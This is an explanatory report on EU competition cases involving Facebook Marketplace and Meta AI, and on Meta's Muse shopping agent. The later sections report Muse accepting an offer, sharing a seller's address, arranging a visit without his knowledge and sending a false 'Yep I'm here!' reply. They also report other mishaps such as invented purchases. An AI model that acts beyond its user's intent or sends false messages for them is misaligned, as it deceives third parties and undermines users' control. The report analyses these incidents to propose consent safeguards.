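The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in June 2021 and reached its decision on 14 November 2024. The Commission found that Meta was dominant in personal social networks and in display advertising on social media, and had abused both positions (*Commission fines Meta €797.72 million over abusive practices benefitting Facebook Marketplace*, 2024).

The first abuse was tying. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Facebook Marketplace*, people who logged in to Facebook saw a Marketplace tab, received notifications about offers and found Marketplace listings in their feeds. They hadn't asked for any of this and couldn't turn it off.

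Alessi (2026), in *AT.40684*, a set of slides on the case, lists the four conditions that the Commission had to establish:

1. Meta is dominant in personal social networks.
2. A social network and a classified ads service are separate products.
3. People can't get Facebook without Marketplace.
4. The tie is capable of restricting competition.

The fourth condition needed the most explanation. A classified site has to attract many buyers and sellers quickly, because each group goes where the other is. Most people also use only one such site. Marketplace got its visitors from Facebook at no cost, while its rivals had to spend heavily to attract theirs. The Commission compared the cost and reach of advertising on Facebook and elsewhere, and concluded that rivals couldn't attract as many visitors by buying ads.

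The Commission also compared Marketplace's growth in sellers and visitors with that of its largest rivals. The results were consistent with an unfair advantage, though a popular new service might grow quickly without one. Under the legal test, the Commission had to prove only that the tie could restrict competition, not that rivals had lost business.

The second abuse concerned the data Meta collects when rival classified sites advertise on Facebook. Meta knows immediately which users click on these advertisements, and its terms allowed it to use that information for Marketplace. For example, if someone clicked on a desk advertisement that a rival had paid Meta to show, Meta could use that click to promote Marketplace to that person or move desks up the listings they saw there.

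The Commission found these terms unfair because Meta had imposed them, they harmed rivals and Meta could sell advertising without them. As with the tying, the Commission didn't need to prove that Meta had used the data, although Alessi notes evidence of past use.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) settled a similar concern without a fine. It accepted commitments from Meta to curb its use of advertising data, according to Stibbe's *Meta fined for Facebook Marketplace’s Unfair Trading Conditions and Tying*. The CMA concluded in its *Meta Final Commitments Decision* that these were enough to address its concerns. Commitments about advertisers' data don't settle how prominently Meta may display Marketplace, so the British case is less relevant to the order of results in shopping mode.

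### Meta's defence and the appeal

In *Our Response to the European Commission’s Decision on Facebook Marketplace* (2024), Meta argued that nobody has to use Marketplace and that many Facebook users don't. It said that when Marketplace launched, people in the European Economic Area had already set up more than 400,000 Facebook groups for buying, selling or promoting goods. By Meta's account, Marketplace made an existing activity easier and gave people an alternative to large established sites.

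Meta also pointed out that those sites were still growing. It named eBay, Leboncoin in France, Marktplaats in the Netherlands and several others, along with Vinted, a newer company that had succeeded despite Marketplace. This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that Marketplace was driving rivals out, but a weaker reply to the Commission's finding, because a site can grow and still have fewer users than it would have had without the tie. Meta also complained that the Commission relied on potential harm, which is partly an objection to the legal test.

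Meta said it doesn't use advertisers' information this way and has built controls to prevent it. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence of past use, since Meta may have stopped.

Meta has asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision. MLex's *Meta’s appeal over Facebook Marketplace fine published by EU court* (2025) reports seven grounds of appeal, including the two abuses, the Commission's market definition, the size of the fine and the remedies. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

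Meta has started to show rivals' listings on Marketplace. In January 2025 it began testing eBay listings in Germany, France and the United States. The next month it launched a programme for other classified-ad sites in Europe. Catawiki and Vendora were the first to join, and Meta expected Tradera and Jofogas to follow that summer. The programme covers goods sold by private individuals, which buyers find on Marketplace and pay for on the partner's website.

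This gives the partners more buyers, but it may also strengthen Marketplace, because someone who can see eBay's desk listings there has less reason to begin a search on eBay. PhoneArena wrote that Meta was trying to become the best "front-end for all second-hand shopping". Wolters Kluwer writes of remedies in general that stopping an illegal practice may not restore competition, because people tend to stay on the site where the buyers and sellers already are.

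### Why Marketplace left the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is a separate EU law that sets rules in advance for very large platforms, called gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. In September 2023 the Commission listed Marketplace among the Meta services that the Act covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop* explains that Meta then had to let people use Marketplace without being Facebook users.

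Marketplace's designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) depended on its being an important way for businesses to reach consumers. Meta limited the number of listings per user at the end of July 2023 and later removed many business sellers. *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke* (Hirst, 2025) put the number removed in the EU at more than 150,000. In March 2024 Meta asked the Commission to remove Marketplace's designation.

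The European Commission agreed on 23 April 2025 to remove Marketplace from the list because it had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. The Commission did not conclude that Marketplace was too small to harm other classified sites. The removal also didn't cancel the 2024 fine, which was imposed under a different law.

On 3 June 2026 the General Court also annulled Marketplace's original listing under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years without considering the July 2023 limit on listings, and hadn't properly explained its reasoning. The Commission told Agence Europe that the ruling would make little difference because Marketplace was already off the list (*European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation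 as gatekeeper*, 2026).

The Next Web's *EU court frees Meta’s Marketplace from gatekeeper rules but keeps Messenger in* notes that the Commission could list Marketplace again with better reasoning. That seems unlikely unless businesses return, because the Commission would also have to address the fall in business users.

For shopping mode, whether Meta AI is listed under the Act may matter more than whether Marketplace is. The Act bans companies from favouring their own services in rankings produced by a listed service. If Meta AI were listed, the ban could protect Marketplace's rivals even though Marketplace isn't listed. The Commission doesn't appear to have listed Meta AI.

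### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

The main EU competition case about Meta AI itself concerns WhatsApp. In 2025 regulators began examining WhatsApp's new terms for businesses. They were concerned that the terms kept other AI companies from offering assistants on the app, which would leave users with only Meta's (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

Meta then offered its rivals access for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to comply and that the Commission had last used such an emergency order in 2019.

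The order is temporary and isn't a finding that Meta broke the law. It lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

The Commission published its full reasoning in October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee restored meaningful access. The investigation has no deadline, and no court appears to have ruled on the order.

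Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in July 2025 about Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. That case is closer to the tying of Marketplace to Facebook, with the assistant in place of the listings service.

Access to WhatsApp affects where people shop, though neither case is about shopping. If Meta AI is the only assistant in WhatsApp, someone who asks for a desk there can see results only from sources Meta has chosen. If WhatsApp also had a rival assistant, that person could ask it for desks from Leboncoin instead.

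These European cases also have limited force in the United States, the only country where Meta has clearly said it launched shopping mode. The main American case is about Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won it in November 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appealed. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the lawsuit. A win for the FTC wouldn't decide how Meta may display Marketplace.

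### How the tests apply to shopping mode

Shopping mode fits the Commission's tying test less well than the Facebook tab did. Users have to choose Shopping from a menu and can use Meta AI without it. Meta AI also competes with ChatGPT and Gemini, and none of these cases includes a finding that it is dominant among assistants.

A regulator could instead start with Facebook, where the Commission has already found Meta dominant. It could argue that Meta ties the assistant to Facebook and that the assistant sends buyers to Marketplace. That argument would need evidence of how many buyers reach Marketplace this way. Meta's apps had 3.60 billion daily users in June 2026, according to Meta (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many used the assistant or its shopping mode.

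Self-preferencing seems the more likely problem. Marketplace listings are easier for Meta to search than ordinary web pages, so a desk listed on another classified site may appear late or not at all. eBay listings might appear through Marketplace, but Meta hasn't said whether shopping mode includes them. It also hasn't said what a classified site without an arrangement like eBay's would have to do to appear, including whether it would have to pay or share data.

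A neutral-looking filter could favour Marketplace even if Meta adds no bonus for its own listings. Suppose a shopper asks for desks within 5 km, and the assistant has the location of every Marketplace desk but not of a desk on another site. If it drops every desk without a location, it will hide the other site's desk even if that desk is within 5 km.

Researchers could test whether Meta AI favors Marketplace listings in its ordering. They could take 100 pairs of similar used desks, toss a coin to decide which desk in each pair to list on Marketplace and which on a rival site, and give both the same price and location. They would then ask Meta AI for desks nearby. If the two sites had an equal chance of coming first, the Marketplace desk would do so in about 50 pairs, and in 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

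A lopsided result still wouldn't prove that Meta intended to favour itself, because the rival's listings might have taken longer to reach Meta's index. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could repeat the test using only desks they knew the assistant could find.

### The case for integration

Including Marketplace saves shoppers time and lets a neighbour with no advertising budget compete with a furniture shop. Rivals promote their own goods too, as Amazon does with its camera search. If Meta alone had to keep its listings out of its assistant, shoppers would lose the local second-hand goods that competing assistants find hardest to offer. Unlike the original Marketplace tab, shopping mode also shows other companies' products beside Meta's listings.

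Saving shoppers time is a good reason to include Marketplace, but not to rank it above similar listings elsewhere, because a neutral order saves just as much time. Web results address the competition concern only if they include other classified sites. A new desk from a furniture shop gives the shopper another choice, but doesn't help a site that competes with Marketplace for used desks. Amazon's example gives Meta limited support, because a dominant company has legal duties that other companies don't.

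Meta could reduce the problem by letting other classified sites send it listings with the price, condition and location in the same format as its own. It might still have a fair reason to rank some of those listings lower, because it may know nothing about a seller on another site and a shopper would want it to account for that risk.

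## What happened when Meta's AI began to handle sales?

Between March and September 2026, Meta's AI went from drafting Marketplace listings to agreeing to sales. In late September, Meta's Muse agent accepted an offer for a Toronto man's keyboard, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup that he says he knew nothing about. Muse is separate from shopping mode, which shows people what is for sale. Muse can also send messages, negotiate and pay, so its mistakes can send strangers to people's homes.

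### Tools for sellers

Meta gave sellers AI tools in March 2026, two months before shopping mode could search Marketplace. A seller uploads photos, and Meta AI drafts the listing and suggests a price based on similar local listings.

That price could be too high if the tool looks only at current listings, because overpriced items stay on the site longest. Suppose that every week people in a town list ten desks at $70, which sell in two days, and ten at $110, which take two weeks. On a typical day, about three of the cheap desks and 20 of the expensive ones are on the site. Their average asking price is about $105, but desks sell for $90 on average. Meta could avoid this by using the prices of items that have sold, but it didn't say which prices the tool uses.

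Meta AI can also reply automatically when a buyer asks whether an item is available. Meta says the reply can include details from the listing, such as the description, price and pickup location. Sellers turn these replies on while creating a listing, and they can preview and edit the text. The feature is quite limited, since it repeats facts that the seller has had a chance to check. But anyone who asks can receive the pickup location, which may be the seller's home.

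In July Meta released Seller, a separate app for people who sell on Marketplace. Dent (2026) wrote in *Meta launches a storefront platform through Facebook Marketplace* that the app "effectively professionalizes" the service. Professional sellers have more to gain from automation, because someone with 40 desks in a warehouse answers the same few questions far more often than someone selling one desk. The warehouse seller also wants buyers to know the location, but a person selling one desk may not want strangers to have their address, so a setting that suits professionals could be a bad default for casual sellers.

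If Meta offers the app to businesses in Europe, it might bring some business users back to Marketplace, which could also affect Marketplace's position under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

### What the Muse agent can do

Meta went much further on 8 September, when it announced Muse, an agent that "books, buys and negotiates" for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, called it a personal shopper and showed a screen where the user authorises the purchase of a pushchair.

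When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, Katie Paul reported that people choose which of their apps to connect, including email, payment and shopping apps. The basic version is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Muse is only for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

Someone who wants a used desk could ask Muse to message several sellers, negotiate with them and buy the best desk. A seller could have Muse answer enquiries and haggle. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so it can agree a price while the seller is at dinner.

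Other companies can limit what Muse does. Amazon has blocked it from shopping on its site, so when a person asks for the cheapest new desk, Muse may miss a cheaper one on Amazon.

People downloaded the agent 3 million times in its first week, according to a Guardian report cited by Arntz (2026) in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*. On 21 October, about six weeks after launch, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). By the end of the month the agent had reached Singapore, where Siew (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen*, expected privacy and safety worries to put some people off.

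People can have an account without letting Muse buy or sell anything. AlphaSense's figure that more than a quarter of weekly users shopped with the agent is better evidence of buying. Meta doesn't appear to have published a figure for selling.

### When Muse should ask first

Muse needs the user's approval for more sensitive actions, but can do lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. A permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or a period of time. For example, a buyer might allow one payment of up to $80 to one seller before Sunday.

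Meta had a good reason not to ask users to approve everything. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so without thinking. But asking too rarely is also dangerous. Paul reported that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Axios noted that Summer Yue of Meta had described an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac.

Meta runs each user's agent on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and kept separate from the others. A tool called Sentinel monitors everything that leaves the machine and checks whether an existing policy authorises the transfer, according to SiliconANGLE.

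Both safeguards depend on how broad the permissions are. Payments are fairly easy to treat as sensitive because money changes hands, but messages are harder to classify because a reply to a Marketplace buyer could be "yes, it's still available" or "come to my flat at nine". If the user has authorised all such replies, a system that checks only for authorisation could allow both.

### The keyboard sale in Toronto

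Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto and reviews consumer technology online, tried Muse less than three weeks after Meta announced it. "I kind of went into it like a guinea pig," he said in an interview quoted in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). He let the agent handle his Marketplace listings for a day, including one for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard at C$15.

华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, which is in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the messages and dates the test to 26 September. Muse accepted an offer, reportedly C$10, that Robb later called "a lowball price". It told the buyer that the keyboard was pickup only and gave the address of Robb's building. Muse and the buyer agreed on a visit between 8 pm and 10 pm that evening.

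The buyer drove for half an hour and arrived at about 9:15 pm, then sent several messages and a photo of the building's door. Robb wasn't home, but at 9:27 Muse replied from his account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating.

Most of these times come from Muse's own summary of the evening. Robb posted the summary on Threads, and *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) quoted it. An agent can be wrong about its own actions, but the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which fits the 23 minutes in Muse's summary.

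The address attracted most of the attention, but the false reply probably did more to waste the buyer's evening, since about half the wait came after it. Meta hasn't publicly explained why Muse sent the reply. The language model, writing as the seller, may have produced the most likely answer to a buyer at the door without checking where the seller was.

Accounts differ on who apologised. According to Muse's summary, as quoted by Constantin, Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and offered another day. 华尔街见闻 reports that Robb himself sent the apology, at 10:27 pm. The reason given was that something had come up that evening. If Muse wrote the apology, this was the second false explanation it gave the buyer on Robb's behalf.

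The buyer refused to make the trip again but would still consider the keyboard if Robb delivered it. The two later made amends, according to Sataua. Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him.

### What the seller had allowed

Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle enquiries about the keyboard. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without asking each time. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

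Robb said he reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that this standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. The template resembles the automatic replies Meta introduced in March, which can also include the pickup location, but it isn't clear whether Muse used that feature.

Before the review was complete, David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that it had asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed that this had happened in his case, saying Muse didn't ask about the sale until the buyer had arrived. After the review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls".

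Singleton and Robb can both be right. Muse may have done only what "Allow Always" permitted, while Robb didn't know it permitted so much. Meta's finding covers only whether the software broke its rules, while Robb objects to the rules themselves. A pickup location is meant for buyers, so Meta could fairly argue that sharing it was part of Muse's job. That argument is weaker for the visit, because a seller who gives an address hasn't agreed to be home at nine.

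Robb makes a living from posts about technology, so he had a reason to publicise a strange result. But Meta hasn't publicly denied that Muse arranged the pickup, and Robb says the company plans to make the permission prompt clearer. He regularly reviews consumer technology, so if he misread what he was approving, many other sellers probably would too.

One sale can't show how often this happens. Singleton implied in his first statement that Meta had already investigated similar reports, but he gave no number. In November, Reuters described posts by Meta employees about other mishaps, including Muse reading Signal messages, posting bank balances and inventing purchases. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta called these isolated incidents. They may be, but a fault affecting one account in 100,000 would still affect 100 people among 10 million.

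### Separate consent for price, address and meeting

Robb's single permission ended up covering three decisions with different risks: how much to accept, whether to reveal his address and when to meet. Accepting C$10 would have cost him C$5, and he could still have backed out before the buyer set off. He couldn't take back his address once the buyer had it. The meeting also committed another person, who spent about an hour driving there and back.

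Arntz warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or agree to meet in person. The remedy is to ask about these things separately. A seller could settle some of them in advance:

| Decision | What the seller could set beforehand | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The lowest acceptable offer | When an offer is below it |
| Address | A public meeting place | Before giving a buyer the home address |
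| Meeting | Times when visits are possible | Before confirming a particular visit |

If Robb had set a minimum of C$12, Muse would have had to ask about the C$10 offer. If he had approved the price but ignored the question about the visit, Muse could have told the buyer that the pickup wasn't confirmed. Regardless of what a seller has consented to, the agent would also need to check that the seller is present before telling a buyer so.

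This approach wouldn't produce many requests, though Meta's worry about sending too many still matters. If a seller has ten items and each attracts eight messages, approving every reply would take 80 decisions. If each item sells once and the agent asks about the price, the address and the meeting every time, the seller would make 30 decisions, and the limits in the table would remove some of those. The agent could also put the three questions on one screen, as long as the seller could accept the price without sharing the address.

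Asking slows the sale, and a buyer who wants a keyboard tonight may go to another seller. That is a small loss on a C$10 keyboard. A professional seller with a warehouse could reasonably let the agent confirm every visit, since staff are there all day.

Arntz also recommends meeting in a public place. This would have worked well for a keyboard, but furniture is hard to move, so the buyer usually has to come to the seller's home. The agent should therefore withhold the full address until the seller has confirmed the visit.

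A clearer prompt would help people understand what they are approving. But if it still offers one "Allow Always" for everything, sellers who want help with routine questions will have to either let the AI share their address and make plans for their evening too, or approve every reply themselves.

### Shopping mode in late 2026

It isn't certain that shopping mode still exists in the form Meta launched in the spring. Meta doesn't appear to have announced closing or renaming it, and the company's help page for Meta AI lists "Shopping" as a menu choice. Help pages can be out of date, so the listing is only moderate evidence that people still saw the option in December.

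Muse Spark is the last model that Meta clearly linked to shopping mode. It is unclear whether shopping requests now go to the original model, the September update (version 1.3) or a later version. The agent also runs on Muse Spark but is a separate product.

Meta also hasn't explained how shopping mode relates to the agent. They overlap most for buyers, since both can help someone find a desk. It would make sense for shopping mode to find one and pass it to Muse, which could message the seller and pay, but Meta doesn't appear to have announced this. Meta could also move product search into the agent and drop the separate mode. A reason to keep both is that many people only want to browse, which doesn't require connecting an email account or a payment card.

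Meta's policy for Meta AI allows it to use conversations to choose ads, but at the launch of Muse it said it would keep people's conversations with that agent separate from advertising. Someone who looks for a desk in shopping mode and then asks Muse to buy it could see desk ads because of the first conversation but not the second. If Meta combines the products, it will have to decide whether it can use the search to choose ads.
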